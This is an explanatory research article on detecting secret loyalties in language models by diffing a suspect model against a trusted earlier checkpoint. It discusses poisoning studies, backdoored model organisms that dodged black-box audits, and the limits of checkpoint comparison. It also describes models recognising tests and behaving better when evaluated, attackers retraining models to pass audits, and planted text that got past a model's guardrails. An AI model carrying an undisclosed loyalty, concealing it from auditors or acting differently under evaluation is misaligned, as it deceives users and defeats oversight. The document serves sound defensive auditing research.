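# Comparing a suspect AI model with a trusted earlier checkpoint to find hidden loyalty to a person or organization

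## What the audit looks for and why questioning the model is not enough

Model diffing means comparing two AI models to learn how they differ. Researchers may compare the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their outputs, or the internal signals they produce while processing the same text. One proposed use is auditing a language model that somebody may have secretly trained to serve a particular person, company or state. The auditor compares this suspect model with a reference checkpoint, an earlier saved version that seems clean, and looks for what changed.

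The main worry behind such audits is that AI could help someone seize power. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an attacker who poisons training data so that advanced systems become secretly loyal and later help the attacker seize power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a milder example of a model that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges users towards North Korea's framing in conversations about sanctions or nuclear policy.

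### Secret loyalty, principal and entity implant

The position paper and research agenda *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

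An auditor cannot see intent in a model's weights. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a badly designed reward could unintentionally make a model loyal to a company's chief executive, and something similar may explain why the chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. It is therefore useful to have a wider term, entity implant, for any trained change that makes a model favour one named entity, intended or not. A secret loyalty is the harmful kind of entity implant, a deliberate and undisclosed change that inclines the model to advance the entity's interests.

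The same essay lists several forms of favour: promoting the principal's interests, working harder or dropping safeguards when a task seems to come from the principal, and simple bias of sentiment, such as flattery or unearned trust. Biased sentiment is by far the easiest to produce. Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which models developed a pro-British sentiment after fine-tuning on general-purpose answers, even though a filter had removed every overt reference to the United Kingdom. Kwon sees a large gap between an entity implant like this and a model that covertly plans on Britain's behalf.

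An openly stated bias is a different problem because outsiders can read it and object. For example, a developer might write a preference for its own interests into its model spec, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with open loyalties like this. A hidden loyalty is designed to escape all three.

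In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour at training time, so that the model inserts vulnerable code when the input contains a certain string, for example. With a full secret loyalty, as Kwon describes it, the attacker fixes a goal ("advance X's interests") and the model works out what would serve that goal in each situation. This difference may make a loyalty harder to detect with existing tools. Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor detector, computes the smallest change to an input that pushes a classifier towards each possible answer. It flags any answer that needs a suspiciously small change, since a trigger works as a shortcut. A loyalty may create no such shortcut, but the model must somehow represent who X is and treat X's interests as special, which gives the auditor something to look for. This is an argument about what loyalty would require,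 and testing it takes loyal models whose internals researchers can examine.

The 2026 agenda sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions:

- Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose, such as a password, to a model that judges for itself in every context whether the moment is right.
- Breadth of action runs from one pre-specified act to whatever the model thinks would help the principal.

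A model that prints one fixed sentence when it sees one password has a narrow trigger and a narrow behavior, and is hardly more than a backdoor. Kwon expects a continuously active loyalty to leave traces of deliberation even in conversations where the model does nothing wrong, whereas a password-triggered one may leave them only when the password is present. This seriously complicates comparing two models on a set of texts, because a narrow loyalty might not show up on any of them.

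Kwon and colleagues propose five lines of work: building models with known loyalties, benchmarking existing defences on them, testing which attacks are feasible, checking whether safety monitors can themselves carry a backdoor, and studying whether interpretability methods can detect a loyalty after training and whether anyone can then remove it. Model diffing is part of the fifth.

### Training stages, activations and steering

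A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and includes instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on scored tasks. Developers save the model's weights at intervals throughout training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint.

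When an implant enters this sequence depends partly on who plants it. The table of attackers in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists direct access to training infrastructure and data for company insiders, but only the poisoning of public datasets for terrorists. States have more routes, including network intrusion and recruiting insiders. An insider could act late in post-training, leaving many clean earlier checkpoints, while poisoned public data could be present from the first weeks of pretraining.

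Inside the model, text passes through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds, for every token, a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. That list is the activation at that layer and token. If the suspect $S$ and the reference $R$ process the same text $x$, then at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ the activation difference is

$$d_{\ell,t}(x) = h^{S}_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{R}_{\ell,t}(x).$$

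One can treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions in that space often correspond to properties a person can name, such as the text being in French or the model being about to refuse. A simple way to find such a direction is to average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from the activations in much the same way.

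To steer a model, the experimenter picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model generates text, and observes how the output changes. If adding $v$ makes the model praise a certain company, $v$ is related to that company.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), linear probes could still decode injected changes of this kind at every later layer tested, including the last ones before the model writes its answer. The experimenters also fine-tuned a model to report such changes, and in a held-out test it reported all 100, with no false alarms in 100 sham trials. So a model can learn to report accurately on its own internals when its trainer wants it to, but someone who plants a loyalty wants the model not to report it.

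Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Much of the research on hidden behaviours uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weight matrix $W$ frozen and learn a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, or rank, and $\alpha$ here is a fixed scaling number. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adjusts about 131,000, under 1% of that. This makes experiments cheap. It also makes them unlike the post-training of a large commercial model, which usually changes far more and in several stages.

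A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately give a known hidden behaviour so that they can test whether an audit finds it. They have two common ways to plant the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate articles, reports or forum posts that describe the behaviour as a fact about the model, then train the model on them as if they were ordinary text. In transcript distillation, they train the model on chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour. The two methods may leave different traces inside the model even when the resulting behaviour looks alike. AuditBench, a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, includes examples of both.

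### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts when the user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit one specific politician. The models were meant to behave like a standard assistant in all other conversations. The condition depends on the meaning of what the user says, so it is broader than a password, but the action is fixed in advance.

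The training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds. In the positive examples, the condition was met, the politician was the right one, and the model encouraged the user. In the wrong-activation examples, the conversation looked similar but the condition was absent, and the model refused. In the wrong-principal examples, the user was just as extreme on behalf of a different politician, and the model refused. Training used a form of transcript distillation with rank-16 adapters.

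Lamerton and Roger also penalised the model for drifting from the original on ordinary conversations, which they drew from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over response tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the fine-tuned model, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Identical models score zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A value of 0.006 nats means that the fine-tuned model gives the tokens that the original would produce about 0.6% less probability, on a geometric average.

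For the evaluation they used conversations from a different generator than the ones behind the training data, and a language model as judge.

| Model | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7B, positive examples only | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
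| 7B, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
| 7B, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7B, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

The activation rate is how often the behaviour appeared in conversations with the right condition and the right politician. The two selectivity columns show how often it stayed absent in wrong-condition and wrong-politician conversations. The judge agreed with hand labels on 45 of 50 conversations. All five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

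The divergence is low partly because training penalised it on this kind of text. Even so, an auditor who compared the undiluted models' outputs with the original's on everyday chat would see very little difference.

Next came the audits, at five levels of knowledge. At level 1 the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that these include secret loyalties. Level 3 adds the activation condition. Level 4 gives the principal instead, and level 5 gives both. At each level Lamerton and Roger applied five static techniques, meaning fixed prompts without an adaptive conversation:

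- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad
- prompting it without the chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well

Each of the five techniques used ten prompts, sampled three times each, which gave 150 completions per model and level. At levels 1 to 3, the verified detection rate was 0% for every technique and every trained model, including the diluted ones. This held across all 3,150 completions, even when the auditor knew the activation condition. When the auditor knew the principal, the highest rate was 17%, for direct questions to the 7B model, and the average over the five techniques was between 3% and 6% on the undiluted models.

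A confession counted only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. This strict criterion was needed because models under this sort of pressure often confess to hidden loyalties that nobody trained into them. The automatic judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and hand review upheld 71. An interrogator therefore faces both loyal models that don't confess and false confessions that sound plausible. None of the three kinds of training example rehearsed a denial, and an attacker who added such training could presumably make the loyalty even harder to uncover by questioning.

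More elaborate conversations did not help much. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, plays out whole scenarios with the target model and scores the transcripts. Over 20 runs per model and level, its scores for the trained and untrained models were largely indistinguishable at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, human annotators saw the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of runs for the three model sizes. But they also saw loyal-looking output in 70% of runs with the untrained 1.5B model, because it helps with many harmful requests regardless of who benefits. A raw count of bad answers is therefore weak evidence of loyalty unless it is compared with the count from a matched control.

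In their principal-swap check, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 Petri audit on the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. Three of Petri's four scores distinguished the real principal from the others. Static prompts gave similar results, with detection rates of 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. At level 4, the Petri check showed no meaningful difference because the behaviour appeared too rarely to compare. The swap therefore confirms a suspicion well enough when the auditor already knows both halves of the secret.

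In the model trained only on positive examples, the loyalty spread to politicians who resembled the principal. One alternative politician triggered it in 9 of 17 conversations, and another in none of 11. The samples are small, but if an implant was made carelessly, an entity-by-entity comparison may flag a whole cluster of similar names.

Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with benign chat until they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty survived, and static detection at level 4 stayed at or below 3.3% for every technique. They kept the number of exposures to poison at about 48,000 throughout and added more benign data, so the result does not show that a small absolute amount of poison would be enough. A comparison with a plain backdoor suggests it would not be. With the same adapter set-up, a backdoor that gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase reached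 100% activation within 896 training samples, while the loyalty needed the full file of some 60,000 to reach about 70%.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each training mix for how concerning they were. In the mix with the highest fraction of poisoned data, 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the middle mix and 1 of 3 in the lowest. These counts are tiny, but a single example this blatant would justify an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler poisoning methods may leave no readable evidence in the data, and an outside auditor often has no access to the training data.

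The study covers only one politician, one training recipe and models of at most 32 billion parameters. The audits may also have failed partly because the loyalty was narrow. Petri triggered it in only 3 of 300 runs on the diluted models, across all levels of auditor knowledge. A loyalty that rarely affects a model's behavior is hard to detect, but it is also of limited use to its principal. Still, the attack took few resources and evaded every black-box method in the study unless the auditor already knew much of the answer.

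Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, which examine the inside of the model. They suggest that these methods may do better, because MacDiarmid and colleagues detected an earlier kind of backdoored model with simple linear probes, and they invite others to try. A mentoring page from the research programme MATS, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, lists white-box audits of secret-loyalty model organisms among its projects. The failure of questioning is a reason to try white-box methods, but it does not show that they will work.

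### From asking to comparing

In principle, an auditor could cover every possibility by questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger describe a procedure in which the auditor lists the plausible principals and activation conditions, audits each pair, and compares the activation rates. The list of principals is manageable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives one author's rough estimate of about 25 high-priority people, or 500 to 2,000 if one counts every insider with access to training infrastructure. Suppose the auditor also considers ten conditions and runs 20 Petri conversations per pair. Auditing 25 people would then take 5,000 conversations, and auditing 2,000 would take 400,000. Ten is an optimistic guess, because nobody can list the conditions in advance.

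An auditor can instead compare the suspect model with a trusted earlier checkpoint. Both models encode who the politician is, what the company sells and which words usually surround the name. Subtracting one from the other should cancel most of that shared knowledge and leave what training changed in between. If a hidden loyalty was implanted in that interval, it is somewhere in the remainder, and the auditor can search there without first guessing what triggers it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists weight differences among the forensic traces that a deliberate insertion leaves, along with logs, data and commit history.

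The comparison works only if the trusted checkpoint predates the implanted loyalty, which the auditor cannot take for granted. Ordinary post-training also changes how a model talks about politicians, companies and states, so many of the differences will be innocent, and the auditor needs some idea of how much change is normal. A real change around one name could come from new facts, a content policy or a deliberate loyalty. A loyalty that appears only under a specific condition may not show up on texts that lack that condition. An attacker who knows which test will be used can also retrain the model until it passes.

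## Choosing the reference checkpoint and knowing what it hides

An auditor comparing a suspect model with an earlier one has to decide which earlier model to use. The choice determines which part of the training the comparison can examine, how much harmless change it also includes, and who had a chance to tamper with both models.

| Reference | Training that the comparison spans | Unrelated change | Who could have tampered with it |
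|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | All of post-training | Large | Anyone who can get text into the pretraining data, and staff who run pretraining |
| Last checkpoint before a given stage | That stage and any later ones | Small, if the stage is short | The same people, plus everyone behind the earlier post-training stages |
| Previous public release | Everything that differs between the releases, possibly including a new pretraining run | Large, sometimes too large for subtraction | Everyone who worked on that release, but nobody after publication if outsiders kept copies |

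A comparison with the base model covers every stage at which an insider could have shaped the assistant's behaviour. It also includes everything else the model learns in post-training, such as answering in turns, refusing some requests, calling tools and writing in a certain style, so a loyalty would be one change among many. Whether the base model or a chat model makes the better reference is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it.

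A checkpoint from just before one training stage, such as reinforcement learning, leaves the auditor much less to search. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters, even when training can adjust all of them. But the auditor needs some reason to suspect that stage, and will usually have to get the checkpoint from the developer.

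One advantage of the previous public release is that outsiders may already have it. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people could have downloaded them before the suspected tampering began. If both releases were trained from the same base model, the auditor can subtract their activations to see the difference between the two courses of post-training. If the developer pretrained the new model from scratch, the two sets of activations have no common coordinates, so the 500th number in one has nothing to do with the 500th number in the other, and the sets may differ in length. The auditor can still compare outputs, but otherwise the comparison is much like one between two unrelated models.

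### What makes a checkpoint trusted

Whether a checkpoint can be trusted depends on what the auditor suspects. If the suspect is an engineer who joined the reinforcement learning team in March, a base model saved in January is a good reference, because the engineer could not have tampered with it. The same model is nearly useless if the auditor suspects that a foreign state flooded the web with poisoned documents two years ago, because it may have been trained on them. *AI Integrity* names the poisoning of pretraining data and of post-training data as the two main attack routes, and a base model is safe only from the second.

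The auditor first needs the checkpoint's provenance, a record of the data and code that produced it. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers keep auditable records of the data they used and its sources, mainly so that they can find poisoned data before training. An auditor can use the same records to judge how likely it is that a reference checkpoint was clean when it was saved.

Custody concerns what happened to the reference checkpoint after it was saved. Access controls and tamper-proof logs, which *AI Integrity* also recommends, show who could have replaced or edited the file.

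A cryptographic hash is a stronger check on custody. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string. If someone recorded the hash when training produced the checkpoint, the auditor can recompute it and check that the file hasn't changed since. A hash first computed on the day of the audit can't show whether the file was changed earlier. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so a checkpoint that was poisoned from the start will pass.

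The last requirement is that the checkpoint be independent of the people under suspicion. They should not have selected the training data, stored the file or kept the only copy of the hash. They should also not choose which checkpoint the auditor receives, because someone who knows when the loyalty was implanted can offer an authentic checkpoint saved afterward. Depositing checkpoints with an outside party during training would remove that option.

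The auditor must also know that the suspect was trained from the reference. EleutherAI published complete evidence of this kind for Pythia, its family of open research models: the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer states (running totals that the training algorithm needs to continue). An outsider can use these to resume training at one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. Commercial developers rarely publish anything comparable.

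### Why a shared loyalty cancels

Let $\theta_k$ be a model's weights after training stage $k$, and let $\Delta_k = \theta_k - \theta_{k-1}$ be the change that stage $k$ made. The final model is the random starting point plus all the changes:

$$\theta_n = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k.$$

If the suspect is the model after stage $n$ and the reference is the model after an earlier stage $m$, subtraction gives

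$$\theta_n - \theta_m = \sum_{k=m+1}^{n} \Delta_k.$$

Every change up to and including stage $m$ has dropped out. The same holds for activations. If $h_k(x)$ is the activation on text $x$ after stage $k$, at some fixed layer and token, then

$$h_n(x) - h_m(x) = \sum_{k=m+1}^{n} \bigl(h_k(x) - h_{k-1}(x)\bigr).$$

If somebody planted the loyalty at or before stage $m$ and later training did not change it, it contributes nothing to the difference between the two models. No method that compares only those differences can detect it, however sensitive the method is.

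In a hypothetical example, a probe scores how favourably a model represents a certain company. The reference checkpoint is a base model that would score 2 if it were clean, but poisoned pretraining data has raised its score to 5. Ordinary post-training adds 0.2, so the suspect model scores 5.2. The auditor sees only a harmless difference of 0.2, because the poisoning raised both scores equally.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes a real case of this kind in the matrix that converts a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. In some base models, this matrix contained groups of problematic vocabulary that remained in the instruction-tuned versions. The paper gives the plausible explanation that a small, sparse update is unlikely to rotate the main directions of a large matrix. Someone who looked only at what changed between the two models would find little,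 even though the groups can be found in either model's matrix.

Later training can also weaken a loyalty that was implanted before the reference checkpoint. The suspect then favours the principal less than the reference does, which is the opposite of what an auditor would expect. An auditor who flags only entities that the suspect favours more than the reference does would miss this, so it's worth checking large changes in both directions.

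An earlier reference checkpoint is less likely to already contain the implanted loyalty, but more unrelated changes separate it from the suspect model. At the extreme, the auditor could use the random weights from before any training. Those certainly contain no loyalty, but comparing against them would not filter out any of the ordinary knowledge the suspect model gained in training.

### Evidence that behaviours can enter during pretraining

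The blind spot matters because someone can plant a behavior before the base model is finished. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

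Gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a base model without further training, and they did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. Separately, they planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text only.

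An earlier study did measure the effects of poisoning after post-training, and one of its attacks resembles an entity implant. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training.

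One set of poisoned documents contained conversations in which a user asked for a comparison, such as whether HP or Epson makes more reliable printers, and the assistant always preferred the same company. The conversations used no trigger. After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models still gave a higher probability to answers that favoured the chosen product, in response to questions worded differently from those in the poisoned documents. The same method made models favour false answers to factual comparison questions.

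This is probably the most relevant pretraining result for an audit of entity implants. The base model's training data already contained the preference, so comparing the finished chatbot with its base would at best show how post-training altered the preference. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the same product pairs they had poisoned, so they showed that the models learned a set of opinions, not a general inclination to help HP. Their models were also trained on only about 5% as much text as the full version of the training run they copied.

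A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after post-training, although the trigger still often made the output degenerate. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned.

An attacker could plausibly reach these quantities. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia by timing edits to coincide with its regular data dumps. Based on Wikipedia's share of the pretraining data they used, that is about 0.27% of the whole dataset. *AI Integrity* also reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

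The newest of these experiments used the most complete training pipeline. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The poison, again 0.1% of the pretraining text, linked a trigger to a harmful command. Post-training, which consisted of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, was entirely clean.

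One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker placing it there. The table shows how often the final agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, for the better of two poison designs.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
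|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds less often than these figures suggest, but an agent in real use makes many attempts. Clean models never issued the command. The poisoned agents did as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks, so capability tests did not reveal the poisoning.

The company-name trigger matters for loyalty audits because the model treats one named organization differently from all others, although it acts against that organization rather than for it. Auditors who test candidate entities one by one for any special treatment would still have a reason to examine this organization, provided that the reference checkpoint wasn't poisoned in the same way.

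### Whether a full loyalty could enter that early

None of these experiments planted a full secret loyalty, and there is reason to think that doing so through pretraining data would be much harder.

Unlike a backdoor, which needs only one association, a loyalty needs a disposition that carries over to situations the attacker never described. An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to instil that disposition with documents alone, without seeing or steering the training that follows. Even in Lamerton and Roger's fine-tuning experiments, a narrow loyalty took far more examples than a fixed backdoor. The developer also shapes the assistant after pretraining, through a long course of post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, post-training removed the harmful-compliance backdoor.

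One reply is that the attacker doesn't have to teach the model most of this. A large model already contains information about who a well-known politician or state is, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave. Its pretraining data includes many examples of advertisers, propagandists and others who push an agenda while seeming neutral. The attacker might only need to connect this information to the future assistant.

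Hu and colleagues' comparison of two poison designs gives this reply some support. One design used sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other used ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. The prose worked better after post-training in most configurations, although it contained no examples of the chat format the model would later use. An attacker could similarly write documents that state whom an AI assistant serves. It is unknown whether a stated loyalty would take hold as well as a stated rule about file paths.

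There is also evidence that broad dispositions can begin in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in the pretraining data affected the finished model's behaviour, and that the effects persisted through post-training. Further fine-tuning on harmless material, multiple-choice questions and Python code, did not make the models drift back towards their state at the end of pretraining. The effect that persisted was a general tendency to behave well or badly, which is broader than a backdoor but involves no loyalty to a particular person or organization.

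Attack success rose with model size in every configuration Hu and colleagues tried, so an attack's failure on small models is little reassurance about larger ones. On present evidence, an auditor should assume that the base model could already have a simple bias for or against a named entity. Pretraining data alone seems less likely to produce a strategic loyalty, but nobody has shown that this is impossible.

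### When later training brings out an early implant

The loyalty may also form in two steps. Early training creates an association with little visible effect, and later training, which may be entirely innocent, turns it into behaviour. This happened in Hu and colleagues' models. The base models rarely issued the harmful command because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. After clean SFT taught them the format, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with the company-name trigger was 92.0%, and it hardly changed in the next two stages.

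To see what a comparison would pick up, imagine four models. Let $h_{00}$ be the activation in a clean base model and $h_{10}$ in a poisoned one, and let $h_{01}$ and $h_{11}$ be the activations after the same post-training recipe. The auditor has only the two poisoned models, and sees

$$h_{11} - h_{10} = \underbrace{(h_{01} - h_{00})}_{\text{ordinary post-training}} + \underbrace{(h_{11} - h_{10} - h_{01} + h_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

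The first term is the change post-training makes to any model, and the second is the change it made only because the poison was there. Neither term includes the poison's own effect on the base model, $h_{10} - h_{00}$.

If the same analysis uses the rate of harmful commands instead of the activations, the interaction between poisoning and SFT accounts for nearly all of the effect, because clean models never issue the command and the poisoned base seldom does. Comparing behaviour on triggered prompts before and after SFT would therefore show a large change, and might lead an auditor to wrongly blame the team that ran SFT.

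The activations could look quite different. If the model already associated the company with the command, and SFT only taught it to express that association in a conversation, then the association is present in both models and largely cancels when they are compared. The remaining differences would be in how the model reads chat markers and chooses its reply. We can't tell from the success rates how much of the association would show up, but researchers could measure it because Hu and colleagues' design includes all four kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues likewise planned to release 105 checkpoints from their poisoning experiments, covering the base, SFT and DPO stages at five model sizes.

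This route can fail because an attacker who plants a belief early can't be sure how later training will generalise from it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar attempt at defence, which trained a model on synthetic documents meant to break the link between reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and wider misbehaviour. The same content does break the link when it is in the prompt during training. But after the model learned to reward hack, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

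An auditor who suspects a mixed case has to treat the base model as suspect too. Clean fine-tuning brought out the behaviour in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so the auditor could briefly fine-tune the base model on chat data known to be clean, then test how it treats each candidate entity. The results would be harder to interpret because this audit has no trusted reference.

### Comparing a chain of checkpoints

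An auditor can compare each checkpoint saved during a training run with the one before it, instead of using a single reference. These differences add up to the same total change, but they also show when each part of it occurred. If the model's treatment of one company shifts sharply between Tuesday's checkpoint and Wednesday's, the auditor can look up which data went in that day and who had access.

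How much this helps depends on how the implant went in. Suppose a loyalty shifts some score by a total of $D$, and innocent training shifts the same score at each of $n$ steps by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the random shifts are independent, they add up to a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ over the whole run. The loyalty stands out by the following ratios:

| How the implant entered | Ratio at the largest single step | Ratio end to end |
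|---|---|---|
| All in one step | $D/\sigma$ | $D/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$ |
| Evenly over all steps | $D/(n\sigma)$ | $D/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$ |

With 16 steps and $D = 6\sigma$, a loyalty inserted at one step produces a shift of six standard deviations at that step, but only 1.5 over the whole run. If the attacker spreads it evenly, the shift is below 0.4 standard deviations at every step. A chain of comparisons therefore catches abrupt insertions well but gradual ones poorly, so the auditor should also run the end-to-end comparison. Real post-training also pushes a model steadily in certain directions, so it is optimistic to assume that the shifts are independent. Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm.

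A chain of checkpoints can extend back into pretraining if the developer kept checkpoints from that stage. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor became effective after the model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, and this happened at a similar relative point in training across model sizes. Someone who knew what to test for could use a series of pretraining checkpoints to find when that happened. Anything the model learned before the first checkpoint in the chain would still cancel out of the comparison.

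### How Anthropic has compared its own checkpoints

Developers already compare checkpoints within a training run, though for other purposes. The best-documented example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. During testing, the model's outputs often described scenarios as artificial, and the model behaved well in those scenarios. Anthropic wanted to know whether this good behaviour was partly due to the model recognising the tests.

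The researchers compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. They used a learned dictionary that breaks each activation into a small number of directions, or latents, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each of several sets of test prompts, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen between the two snapshots. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, latents for fake, suspicious or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most. On one of these sets, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own comments about being in a test.

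Anthropic then suppressed these latents and related directions in 100 tempting scenarios by steering the final model away from them. The model had misbehaved in none of the scenarios without intervention, but suppressing some directions raised the rate to up to 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents produced no misconduct, so the comparison had found something that influenced the model's behaviour. For the same question, Anthropic also compared the final model's output scores with those of two references described above, the earlier snapshot and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4.

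The results depended heavily on the text used. On documents like those used in pretraining, the latents barely changed between snapshots. On random chat prompts they changed a lot, but mostly in ways related to conversation formatting. The revealing changes appeared on scenarios that Anthropic had built around the behaviour in question. A loyalty auditor can't count on having such texts, because the auditor usually doesn't know what activates the loyalty.

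In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voices suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Because this compares releases, it doesn't show when in training the ability grew.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the ranking of latents across several post-training checkpoints and separately tracked selected latents on transcripts from reinforcement learning. While tracking these latents, the researchers noticed one that became much more active early in post-training and raised the probability of the words "loyal" and "faithful". It was active on tool calls, formatting marks, seemingly random pieces of images, and parts of the sentence "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic."

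This is weak evidence of loyalty to anyone. The latent was active in a mixed set of contexts, and an assistant that names its developer when introducing itself is doing nothing secret. But the timing illustrates the problem with late references. An auditor who compared the final model with a checkpoint from the middle of post-training would have found the latent active in both, so it might not have appeared among the changes. Anthropic was also auditing itself, using checkpoints it had made, stored and selected. That is reasonable for a developer studying its own model, but it would not satisfy an outsider who suspected the developer.

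## Measuring average differences in activations

The simplest way to compare the internals of a suspect and a reference model is to measure the average difference between their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this measurement, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL averages the difference over ordinary web text unrelated to the suspect's training. Even on this text, the difference was often enough to work out what the training was about. This is surprising because a model trained on false baking tips, for example, has no obvious reason to process the opening of a news article differently.

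### From 10,000 texts to five vectors

The auditor runs the suspect $S$ and the reference $R$ on the same $N = 10{,}000$ texts and records the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each token position $j$, the auditor subtracts one model's activations from the other's and averages over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{S}_{\ell,j}(x_i) - h^{R}_{\ell,j}(x_i)\bigr), \qquad \ell = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor,\quad j = 1,\dots,5,$$

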